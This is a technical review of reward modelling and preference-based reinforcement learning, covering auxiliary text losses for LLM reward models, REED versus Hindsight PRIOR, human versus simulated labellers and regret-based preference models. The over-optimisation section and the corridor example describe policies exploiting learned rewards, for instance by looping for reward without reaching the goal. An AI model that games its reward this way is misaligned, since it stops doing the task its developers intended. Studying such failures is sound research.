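Researchers trained reward models with language-modelling losses before REED. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained networks to judge whether a solution was correct, and found that adding a language-modelling loss improved them. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) combined a preference loss with a language-modelling loss on the preferred response, which helped their models transfer to new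 preference data. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes the same combination.

The most thorough test is by Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Developers normally turn a language model into a reward model by replacing its language head, the layer that outputs token probabilities, with a new layer that outputs a score. The new layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort the features that the model learned from text. Yang and colleagues keep the language head and add the reward head beside it, so that both use the same hidden states. The combined loss is

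L = (1 − α) L_preference + α L_text

with L_text = −log σ(β log π(y⁺ | x)) in the version they recommend. Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, π the probability from the language head, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). By default, α is 0.01 and β is 0.1.

Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1. Then log π is −200, and L_text is log(1 + e²⁰), or about 20. After weighting, the text loss adds 0.2 to the total, which is noticeable but smaller than the preference loss of 0.69 for a reward model that scores two responses equally.

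REED learns from unlabelled transitions, whereas this method uses only the responses in the labelled pairs. It gets extra information from them by having a target at every token instead of one label per pair.

Yang and colleagues trained their reward models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. They tested them on held-out pairs from that collection and on two other datasets with different kinds of prompts and responses. The table shows the percentage of pairs that a two-billion-parameter model ranked correctly. In the "frozen" rows, only the reward head was trained.

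| Labels | Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Preference loss | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Preference loss, frozen features | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Preference loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Preference loss, frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
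| 400,000 | Preference loss | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Preference loss, frozen features | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

On the two unfamiliar datasets, training with the text loss on 40,000 labels works better than training with the preference loss alone on 400,000, though it works slightly worse on familiar data. The gain on unfamiliar data doesn't shrink steadily as labels are added. On HHH-Alignment, it is 6.8 points with 8,000 labels, 8.4 with 40,000 and 6.4 with 400,000.

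With a seven-billion-parameter model, the benefit depends more on the number of labels. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, the text loss raised the average score from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 labels, and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000.

Smaller differences on RewardBench call for caution. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, retrained the smaller model with the text loss on 40,000 labels and measured an average of 73.0, where Yang and colleagues had reported 69.5. On the safety questions, they measured 80.8, compared with 65.4 in the original. The 3.5-point gap in average score between these two implementations of the same method is more than half the 5.0-point gain over plain preference training that Yang and colleagues reported.

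### Over-optimisation

A reward model also has to remain reliable when a policy searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. Over-optimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. Yang and colleagues measured over-optimisation with a simulated teacher, a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. The teacher labelled 20,000 pairs and later evaluated the results.

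In one test, a language model generated up to 405 responses per prompt, and the learned reward model selected the best. When the learned reward model was the same size as the teacher, the teacher's average score for the selected responses reached about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. In another test, the researchers trained the language model on the learned reward. This test was severe because they switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. The learned scores and the teacher's scores rose together with the text loss, but without it the teacher's scores soon began to fall while the learned scores rose.

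The advantage persisted with 25% of the labels flipped. The text loss can't detect flipped labels, so on those pairs it trains the model to imitate the response the teacher rejected. That response is still ordinary text, so imitating it may protect the features almost as well.

### Preserved features explain more than dynamics

The results with 8,000 labels support Yang and colleagues' explanation. On HHH-Alignment, ordinary training scores 3.7 points lower than keeping the pretrained features frozen, so adapting the features to the labels apparently damaged something useful. On MT-Bench, the two methods are level. With more labels, freezing the features becomes the worse choice. The text loss lets the features adapt while discouraging changes that would harm text generation.

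The choice of prediction task seems to matter little when labels are plentiful. Two alternatives to the imitation loss train the language head to favour the preferred response over the rejected one, without requiring either to have a high probability. With 400,000 labels, they score 79.2 and 79.7 on HHH-Alignment, about the same as the imitation loss, but with 40,000 labels the imitation loss does better. Cobbe and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, greatly improved their verifiers, although it supplies no information about text or the world.

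Zhou and colleagues tested whether token probabilities improve a reward model. Their method starts from the model with the text loss and trains it to give similar rewards to neighbouring prefixes of a response, especially when a language model assigns the next token a high probability. With 40,000 labels, the average RewardBench score rose from 73.0 to 75.8. It rose to 75.2 without the token probabilities, so most of the gain came from the other parts of the method.

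Nikulkov applies temporal consistency to the scores themselves. One of the two added losses is

Σₖ (r(x, y₀..ₖ) − sg[r(x, y)])²

which pulls the score of each prefix y₀..ₖ towards the final score of the response, with the stop-gradient on the target. If a prefix leads equally often to final scores of 0 and 2, the best prediction is 1. In a model with eight billion parameters, accuracy when judging only the first half of each response rose from 52.0% to 74.3%. Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed, from 90.3% to 90.4%. Scores for partial responses are useful for assigning credit during training, but learning them did not make the model a better judge of finished text.

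The gains in text therefore more likely come from general regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps a network from fitting its labels too closely. A direct test would replace the text loss with a penalty on changes to the hidden states, or pair each response with the wrong prompt. REED's image-augmentation control similarly tested whether an extra task had to involve dynamics to help.

### Rewards from explicit world states

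For agents, a reward model could use a description of the world's current state. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, tested this on 2,454 trajectories from five text environments covering household tasks, science experiments, text adventures, online shopping and block stacking. The true reward rises evenly from 0 to 1 along an expert's solution and stays at 0 for random behaviour. They measure error as

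D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards along a trajectory. D is 0 for a perfect correlation and about 0.71 for none.

StateFactory uses a language model to turn observations and the goal into objects with attributes. It then matches each goal object to the most similar object in the current state. Suppose the goal is a hot mug in a cabinet, and the mug is in the cabinet but cold. If the similarity is 1 for location and 0.2 for temperature, the reward is their average, 0.6.

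| Input to the similarity score | Error D |
|---|---|
| Raw observations | 0.57 |
| State described in plain text | 0.43 |
| State divided into objects | 0.35 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.30 |

Using explicit states nearly halves the error, partly because text similarity works poorly on raw observations. A naive baseline that ignores the content of the observations has an error of 0.54. The language model that extracts the states has an error of 0.322 when it judges progress directly from the trajectory, close to StateFactory's 0.297, and it does better than StateFactory on block stacking and text adventures. A reward model trained on all five environments has an error of 0.282, but models trained on only one environment have errors 138% higher on average in the others.

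Ranking candidate actions with StateFactory raised an agent's success rate from 34% to 56% on the household tasks and from 23% to 35% on the science tasks. The agent without StateFactory did not rank candidates, so choosing among several actions may account for some of the improvement. The benchmark also provides little evidence about transition knowledge, because StateFactory extracts states from observations it has already received, without having to predict them.

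### Giving a reward model predicted outcomes

Agent reward models usually score a step without explicitly predicting its outcome. *AgentPRM* (2025), for example, trains its model by squared error to estimate the chance of eventual success after each action. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) instead uses a separate world model to describe the page that each candidate action would produce, and gives this description to the reward model as input for its choice.

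The experiment used the same base model, preference labels and training procedure with and without predictions. The reward model ranked the preferred action above all four alternatives in 55.8% of cases without predictions, 67.6% with predictions from an existing web world model, and 72.7% with predictions from a new world model. The result without predictions comes from an earlier publication, so unreported differences in training could explain part of the gap.

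The new world model learns from a matching task. A second language model reads its description and must choose between the true next page and one produced by a different action on the same page. This comparison is stricter than the one in REED's contrastive loss when REED's wrong candidates come from unrelated moments. With descriptions from the original language model, the second model chose correctly 62.9% of the time. Training the original model on the matching task raised this to 80.8%, while training it instead to reproduce the full page, on the same data, lowered it to 47.8%, which is about chance. A page can be mostly predictable from the previous one, so a loss over all of its content gives little weight to what the action changed.

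*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. An agent proposed four actions at each step of a household task, and a critic trained to estimate the chance of success scored the predicted result of each. The experiment varied only the source of the predictions, keeping the policy and critic fixed.

| How the agent chose among its actions | Success rate |
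|---|---|
| Majority vote, no predictions | 56.9% |
| Predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| True next states | 70.4% |

An ordinary language model provided half of the trained world model's gain, and training on transitions provided the other half. The trained model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. These results are fairly direct evidence that knowledge of transitions can help score actions. However, the critic learned from task success rather than preferences, and it received the predictions as input instead of learning to make them.

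### Next-observation losses and their controls

We found no controlled test that compares an agent reward model with and without its own next-observation loss. The closest evidence is about policies. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an agent to predict the next observation before it learns from task success. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains the agent on both objectives together and gives less weight to unpredictable tokens.

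Other researchers question whether the whole observation is the right target to predict. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* that this target may omit the dynamics most relevant to a decision, and instead build targets from what the agent needs to know before acting. *Model What Matters* (2026) reports that predicting full observations gave unstable results, sometimes worse than reinforcement learning alone.

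Che and colleagues tested whether the predictions have to be correct. They trained three agents with the same procedure, rewarding one for predicting the true next observation, another for predicting an observation from a different transition, and a third at random. The table shows results on household tasks.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success, actions listed | Success, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
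| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

When the prompt listed the available actions, training on mismatched observations produced about 89% of the gain from training on true observations, and training on random rewards produced about 73%. Without the list, the agent trained on true observations did worst of the three. All three took fewer invalid actions and repeated themselves less often than the untrained agent, which could explain much of their improvement.

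A reward model doesn't choose actions, so it can't improve by avoiding invalid ones, and these percentages may not carry over to it. The mismatched control would work equally well for a reward model, though. Researchers could train the same model on the same preferences with true next observations, with mismatched ones and with no prediction loss, then compare its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. If true observations led to higher accuracy than mismatched ones, that would be evidence that the model had learned something useful about dynamics. If true and mismatched observations helped equally compared with no prediction loss, regularisation would be the simpler explanation.

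## What simulated teachers and standard benchmarks leave untested

Controls such as mismatched observations can show what a single added loss contributes, but the robot experiments have more basic gaps. None of them compares REED with Hindsight PRIOR, and they provide little evidence on whether either method reduces the number of labels needed from a human teacher.

### Why REED and Hindsight PRIOR cannot be ranked

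The REED and Hindsight PRIOR experiments share eight tasks, but REED uses only image observations for three of them, and Hindsight PRIOR never uses image observations. Neither paper tests the other's method, and their set-ups differ in most details that affect a score.

| | REED | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, locomotion | 50 to 2,000 | 100 or 1,000 |
| Labels, Meta-World | 2,500 to 20,000 | 400 to 10,000 |
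| Steps per segment | 50 on locomotion, 25 on Meta-World | 50 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Score on Meta-World | Normalized return | Normalized success rate |
| PEBBLE's learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0005 (walker, cheetah), 0.0001 (quadruped), 0.0003 (Meta-World) |

The closest match is walker-walk. With 100 labels, Verma and Metcalf report 0.60 for Hindsight PRIOR and 0.46 for PEBBLE, a gain of 0.14. In the experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, the better version of REED leads PEBBLE by 0.45 with 50 labels (0.66 against 0.21) and by 0.26 with 250 (0.85 against 0.59). REED therefore gains more over its own baseline, but this is one task, and only REED had settings tuned to it.

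Scores on the quadruped task show how little can be concluded from comparing results across papers. Verma and Metcalf report 0.66 for PEBBLE, but it is unclear whether this was with 100 or 1,000 labels. In the REED experiments, PEBBLE scored 0.38 with 50 labels, 0.53 with 250 and 0.86 with 1,000. Under either budget, the same baseline differs between the two papers by more than 0.1, which is as large as many of the gains under discussion.

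The reported uncertainties aren't comparable either. Verma and Metcalf report a Meta-World average of 0.66 ± 0.002. Recomputing the figure from their six task scores shows that 0.002 is the variance between tasks. It doesn't measure how much the average would change with new seeds, so it isn't evidence that their result is more precise than REED's, which typically have ± 0.2.

On Meta-World, the ranking of two methods could depend on whether they are scored by return or success rate. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reports that its method earned the highest return on door-open but had a relatively low success rate, and attributes this to an imprecise reward function that agents can exploit. *Meta-World+* (2025) warns that published results mix two versions of the reward functions, which differ in scale and design philosophy, so the results are not comparable. In preference learning,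 the version affects both the measured return and the training labels, because the simulated teacher uses the same reward to choose them.

### A matched experiment

A fair test would train four agents on each task, all with REED's reward network: one on preference labels alone, one that adds next-state prediction, one that adds Hindsight PRIOR's loss, and one that adds both. They should all use the same network design because that design alone accounted for much of REED's apparent gain on manipulation tasks. The contrastive loss would be the better choice for next-state prediction, since the distillation loss collapsed on Meta-World. All four agents should also have the same number of labels per session, segment length, learning rate and amount of tuning.

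The fourth agent, which has both additions, shows whether their gains add up. Suppose the scores are 0.4 with neither addition, 0.6 with prediction alone and 0.5 with the attention loss alone. If the gains were independent, the fourth agent would score about 0.7. A score of 0.6 would mean that the attention loss adds nothing once the features predict the next state.

Such an experiment needs more runs than either paper used. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, ten seeds per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25. With five seeds per agent, the difference would have to be 0.35 for the same chance of detection, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 63. Testing whether the gains add up takes twice as many seeds per agent for an effect of the same size, because it uses four uncertain averages instead of two. This would take a lot of computation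 but is feasible in a simulator.

With people as teachers, 63 runs per agent would be impractical, so a smaller human test should follow the simulated one. *RIME* offers a good protocol. For each of five labellers, the researchers started both algorithms at the same time and shuffled their clips together, so the labeller didn't know which algorithm had produced a pair. Each answer then went back to the algorithm that had produced the pair.

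### Later baselines and one rerun of REED

No independent group appears to have replicated either method. Later papers mostly use PEBBLE and its older extensions as baselines. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, uses PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net. Gao and colleagues tested Hindsight PRIOR's added loss with weights from a demonstration, but did not run the full method with its world model.

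The omitted comparison with *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) would have been especially informative. In that paper, the teacher marks the steps that decided each preference, so the teacher, rather than the world model, identifies which steps matter. The method measures how strongly the predicted reward at each step responds to small changes in the state and action. An added loss raises this sensitivity at the marked steps and lowers it elsewhere, and a further penalty keeps the number of sensitive steps small.

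Karalus reports faster learning with 700 comparisons on three simulated robots, but the teacher was a program and the baseline was PEBBLE. Adding Hindsight PRIOR as a second baseline would show how much of the teacher's information a world model can recover without marking. With a human teacher, marking time would also matter, because 700 marked comparisons take longer than 700 plain ones.

The only further run of REED comes from a team that overlaps with the original one. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained distillation REED with the original network and settings. On walker-walk with 1,000 error-free simulated labels, it scored 0.77. In the original experiments, it had scored 0.90 and PEBBLE had scored 0.85. The new study did not include PEBBLE, so its results can't show whether REED's advantage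 held.

It is hard to tell whether chance explains the drop, because the published spreads don't measure variation between seeds alone. The study gives a spread of 0.28 for the first 190,000 steps and 0.03 for the remaining 310,000. If these were standard deviations across seeds, the spread for the whole run could be at most 0.38 × 0.28 + 0.62 × 0.03, or about 0.13. The printed value is 0.25, so it must include changes during training. The original REED paper describes its spreads in the same words. If it computed them the same way, standard errors derived from them are unreliable too.

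### What a simulated teacher takes for granted

The standard simulated teacher prefers the clip with the larger summed reward, and REED and Hindsight PRIOR both assume the same rule when they fit the reward network. The benchmark therefore does not test how well either method works when people judge clips in some other way. A method designed for such people gains no advantage on the benchmark, and may score lower than methods that assume the summed-reward rule.

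People don't fully accept the summed-reward rule even after instruction. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught one group that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far, and another group that the better path is always the one with the higher score still achievable. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), average agreement with the rule taught was 4.2 in the first group and 6.3 in the second. The second rule reflects the regret-based view that Knox and colleagues defend.

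A person's judgement can also depend on things outside the clip, such as beliefs about what the agent can do, which B-Pref's simulated teachers do not model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that these beliefs significantly affect preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs.

Human preferences also depend on how a movement looks. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. For some kinds of pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true return, because high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. They did so even though the interface showed each clip's return as a tiebreaker. Seeing the returns probably pulled their other answers towards the simulated teacher's, so the study may understate how much human and simulated teachers differ.

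These deviations are systematic, whereas the mistake teacher flips labels at random. Systematic errors could do more harm, because a network can learn a consistent bias as if it were part of the task, while random errors partly cancel. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by training PEBBLE to sweep an object into a hole with uniform errors and with seven kinds of error that depend on the clips. With 20% of labels wrong, the average return was 217 for uniform errors and between 187 and 872 for the others, six of which were above the uniform result. With 30% wrong, only three of the seven were above it. The standard deviations are often as large as the averages, so the ranking is very uncertain. The error rate alone evidently doesn't determine how much damage the errors do, and neither REED nor Hindsight PRIOR has been tested with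 errors that depend on the clips.

### Labels from people

The 2024 rerun of REED also used labels from people, which makes it the most relevant comparison of human and simulated labels. The researchers recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries to judge a simulated walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. About 50 people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. After each of ten sessions, the reward network trained on 100 new labels. The table gives normalized returns under the benchmark's own reward.

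| Period of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 190,000 steps | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Remaining 310,000 steps | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole run | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Simulated | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Human and simulated labels work equally well until the last session, when their results diverge, most of all for standing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to guide the agent further once its behaviour is close to the target. The scoring method may also contribute to the gap. The same benchmark reward generated the simulated labels and scored the agents, so an agent that stands in a way people prefer could still score lower. Asking a second group of people to compare the finished agents would show whether the gap comes from poor guidance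 or from people preferring different behaviour than the benchmark rewards.

At the very start, human labels worked better than simulated ones. After one session on the same clips and 20,000 further steps, agents trained on human labels scored 0.66 for standing and 0.87 for walking, compared with 0.54 and 0.69 for agents trained on simulated labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. When two clips of flailing are equally bad, people call them equal, whereas the simulated teacher always chose one, however small the difference in return.

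Agreement between the two sources predicted performance poorly. In the first session their labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running, yet running had the smallest difference in score. Selecting the 100 pairs on which people agreed most did not help either, and for walking it lowered the score to 0.56, from 0.87 with random pairs. This may be because clear-cut pairs teach the network less.

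This is also a favourable version of human feedback. The participants gave about 280,000 judgements to produce 3,000 training labels, more than 90 per label. In the first session they agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, so a single user's answers would have been much noisier than the majority's.

Other studies mostly find a small average difference between human and simulated teachers, with large exceptions. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, though each human result came from a single run. *MENTOR* (2024) reports that human and simulated labels disagreed 10% to 20% of the time on a pushing task and a navigation task but led to similar learning speeds. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people mislabelled 5% to 10% of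 pairs. Simulated errors at those rates made little difference in most games but severely reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. These errors explained only part of the gap between human and simulated teachers.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one method on seven datasets and reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones. The whole drop comes from two walker datasets. On one of them, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, far more than the variation across its five seeds. Some of REED's best results also come from walkers.

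When choosing between methods, the main question is whether human labels change their ranking or the size of the gaps between them. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) suggests human labels can change the gaps. Two of its methods performed about the same with human and simulated labels, while a third did much worse with simulated labels. The paper concludes that the two kinds of label should not be treated as interchangeable. REED has been tested with human labels, but the human study trained no PEBBLE agent on them, so it doesn't show how the two methods compare under human labels. Verma and Metcalf used only simulated teachers.

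### What an average over training hides

The human study also shows that averaging normalized return over all of training can hide how the agent performs later on. For standing, the returns from the two kinds of label differ by 0.22 over the whole run, but by 0.01 before the last session and 0.35 after it. For walking with simulated labels, the average return is 0.77 over the whole run but 0.91 over the last 310,000 steps, and the later figure is the one needed to decide whether to use the finished agent.

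The average also depends on when training stops. If that walking agent had stayed at 0.91 until a million steps, its score would have risen from 0.77 to 0.84 with no change in the reward network or the policy. A method that learns slowly scores lower in a short experiment than in a long one. REED's score of 0.66 on walker-walk with 50 labels could come from an agent that reaches 0.9 late or one that levels off at 0.7. The published learning curves help distinguish these cases, but the tables and headline claims use the average.

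Comparing scores with the reference agent's can also mislead at early checkpoints, when the reference agent hasn't learned much either. After the first session in the human study, the running agents scored 1.01 and 0.96, which would normally mean that they had matched an agent trained on the true reward. Probably none of the three could run yet. The average gives these early ratios the same weight as those from the end of training. The problem is worse for the normalized success rate, which is undefined until the reference agent first succeeds.

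Reporting the final return, the number of steps needed to reach a fixed level, and the average separately would avoid most of this confusion. It would also help explain how these methods work, because better features might only speed up learning, while better credit assignment might raise the level at which learning stops, and these effects can't be separated using a single average.

### Labels saved and computation spent

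On locomotion, REED saves little human time. PEBBLE needs about 370 labels on the walker to match REED with 50, and at three to five seconds per comparison, one person could provide the extra 320 in 16 to 27 minutes. On manipulation from images, matching PEBBLE's 20,000-label performance with 5,000 labels would save 12 to 21 hours, but this is where the evidence that next-state prediction causes the saving is weakest.

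The extra computation is large by comparison. With the walker settings, the ten sessions happen when the buffer holds between 10,000 and 190,000 transitions. If every pass covers the whole buffer, REED makes about 1.7 million updates to each of its three prediction networks, or roughly ten updates per environment step in total. The networks are small, so this may still be cheaper than half an hour of an expert's time.

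Hindsight PRIOR has a different drawback, the extra computation it needs. Besides training the world model, it recomputes the attention weights of the labelled segments when it updates the reward. With 10,000 labelled pairs of 50-step segments, a single pass feeds a million steps through the transformer. Unusually, Kazantzidis and colleagues measure the user's time and the computing time as well as performance, so readers can see such trade-offs.

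Neither method needs additional experience from the environment, and an agent that learns faster needs less of it. On a physical robot, this could matter more than the labels. Hindsight PRIOR reached full success on door-open about 200,000 steps before the competing methods. At 20 actions per second, a robot would need nearly three hours of continuous operation to take those steps, plus time to close the door after every attempt.

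## What knowledge of transitions does not reveal about preferences

Even a reward network that models the dynamics perfectly could learn the wrong reward. People may judge the quality of decisions instead of adding up rewards, or care about the order of events. The labelled clips may fit several explanations of what people want, and a reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Better prediction alone solves none of these problems, though transition data can sometimes help if a method uses it differently.

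### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Suppose an agent in a corridor receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip, the agent starts three steps from the goal and walks two steps towards it. In another, it starts at the same place and walks two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual preference model predicts that people will choose each equally often, but most people would probably prefer the first.

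The model proposed by Knox and colleagues accounts for this with regret, which measures how much worse a clip's decisions are than the best available ones. Let V*(s) be the highest return the agent can still achieve from state s. When the environment has no randomness, a segment that starts in s₀ and ends in sₙ has

regret = V*(s₀) − [summed reward + V*(sₙ)]

In the corridor, V* is minus the distance to the goal. The first clip has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, because it wastes no steps. The second has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. The model puts the difference in regret into the same logistic formula as before, which gives a 98% probability that a person prefers the first clip.

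When outcomes are random, the regret of each step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q* is the expected return of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal action therefore has no regret even if it turns out badly, and buying a lottery ticket is still a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models on people who directed a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. They explained the rewards as amounts of money, let each participant practise, and dropped those who seemed not to understand the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out preferences, the cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made, so regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual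 choices well.

A separate check supports the idea that people look beyond the rewards in a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. This is good evidence against the pure summed-reward model, but it comes from one small grid with known rewards. People may find it harder to recognise good decisions when watching a robot with many joints.

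### What the network learns when people judge by regret

Next-state prediction does not correct a wrong preference model. With an auxiliary loss, the network minimises

L = L_preference(r̂) + λ L_prediction(φ)

where φ stands for the features and λ for the weight of the prediction loss. REED minimises the two terms in turn instead of adding them, but the argument is the same. The first term depends only on the rewards that the network gives to the labelled steps. Two networks that give the same rewards have the same preference loss, however well or badly they predict the next state.

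In the corridor, a network that gives every step its true reward of −1 predicts a 50% preference and has a loss of 0.69. If 98% of people choose the first clip, the network can reduce the loss to 0.09 by making the first clip's total reward 4 higher than the second's. It can do this by giving 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away. These values are the optimal advantages, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), or negative regrets, so the network has learned how good each decision is, even though its output is called a reward.

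Mistaking advantage for reward is often harmless. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, an agent trained on the exact advantages has the same optimal policies as one trained on the true reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all other actions have negative advantages, so the agent maximizes its return by taking the best action each time. It may also learn faster, because the immediate reward already reflects long-term consequences. In 100 small grid worlds, agents learned faster on advantages inferred from simulated regret-based labels than on the true reward.

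The danger comes from a constant added to every reward, which comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine. Adding 1.5 to both rewards in the corridor makes them 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. The preference loss does not change, but the agent now gains 1 every time it steps forward and back, so without discounting it does best by never reaching the goal. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, using the learned advantages as rewards gave a different result from choosing the action with the highest advantage. In 73 of those 75, whether the agent could gain reward by going round in a loop predicted which approach did better.

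A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the episode has ended and fix the reward of those extra steps at 0. In the delivery study, without such clips, the summed-reward model scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal, while the regret model scored 0.999. With the clips, both models performed near-optimally on the full dataset. The problem cannot be detected on benchmarks whose episodes all have the same length.

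Regret-based labels could also change how well dynamics-aware methods work. An advantage depends on what an action leads to, so features trained to predict the next state might help a network learn it, but Hindsight PRIOR could do worse. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in three steps, with advantages of (0, −2, 0), and the world model's attention weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The redistribution loss would push the rewards towards (−1, −0.6, −0.4), so most of the penalty would fall on the two correct decisions.

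Transition data can help more directly if it enters the preference model. To estimate regret, Knox and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w. They then estimate the successor features ψ for a set of policies, where ψ is the expected sum of φ after a given state and action. The expected return of each policy is ψ · w, and the highest of these returns approximates V*. Since ψ can be estimated from transitions without preference labels, the labels are needed only to learn w.

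The approximation is only as good as the policies in the set, and it requires suitable features. When those features are unknown, Knox and colleagues suggest learning them with self-supervised tasks, including next-state prediction. It would therefore make sense to test REED's features with a regret-based likelihood.

### The value of a gamble

Some questions about value remain open even when the summed-reward model is correct. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action gains 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, making it the better choice, but loses 0.5 on average if the prize is 9.

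An error-free teacher who compares the outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. A perfect world model provides the odds, which are even, but not the value of the prize. In a test on ten random grid worlds with a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 50, a learner with 3,000 error-free labels based on summed reward did not find a near-optimal policy in any of them. With regret-based labels, it found one in all ten, because those labels are based on comparing the decisions and not just their outcomes.

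A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise determine the size of rewards as well as their order, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. This is less useful in practice when the difference is large, because mistakes are then rare. With a prize of 9, such a teacher would wrongly prefer the safe action to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons, and with a prize of 11, about once in 60,000. Telling the two prizes apart would take thousands of labels on this one pair. Asking the person to compare the gamble as a whole with the safe action would take far fewer labels.

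### Preferences about order and history

A sum over single steps cannot express a preference about order. Suppose a cleaning robot starts in a hallway, cleans the kitchen, returns, cleans the bathroom and returns again. A second clip shows the same two trips in the opposite order, and the owner prefers the first clip because the kitchen is cleaned first. If the state records only the robot's position, the two clips contain the same state-action pairs, so every reward function gives them the same total. The predicted preference stays at 50% and the loss at 0.69, no matter how many labels the owner provides.

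The regret model doesn't help here, because it also adds up one number per step. A perfect world model doesn't help either, because a state can contain everything needed for prediction and still omit something the owner cares about. The robot's position and action are enough to predict its next position, so remembering which room it has already cleaned would not improve the prediction.

The usual solution is to add the missing history to the state. A flag that records whether the kitchen is clean would distinguish the two bathroom trips, and the network could reward cleaning the bathroom only when the flag is set. Next-state prediction would probably help preserve this flag, because it rarely changes and is easy to predict. But if a recurrent network learns its own memory and trains only to predict positions, nothing in that objective trains it to remember the kitchen, just as nothing trained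 the encoder in the two-bit example to keep the random bit. The preference labels would have to do that. The policy also needs access to the memory, or it cannot act on the learned reward.

It is hard to say how often real preferences depend on history in this way. The Preference Transformer uses the preceding steps to score the current one, but it also learns how much weight to give each step, so its success on the maze tasks does not show how much history alone contributed.

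Giving the network the relevant history may not be enough either. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward network for a simulated robot arm that scratches a person's itch. A proper scratch requires the tool to touch the right place, move far enough from its previous point of contact, and press gently. The network received the tool's current and previous position and force as inputs. After the network was trained on 52,326 comparisons, an agent trained on its learned reward succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for an agent trained on the true reward.

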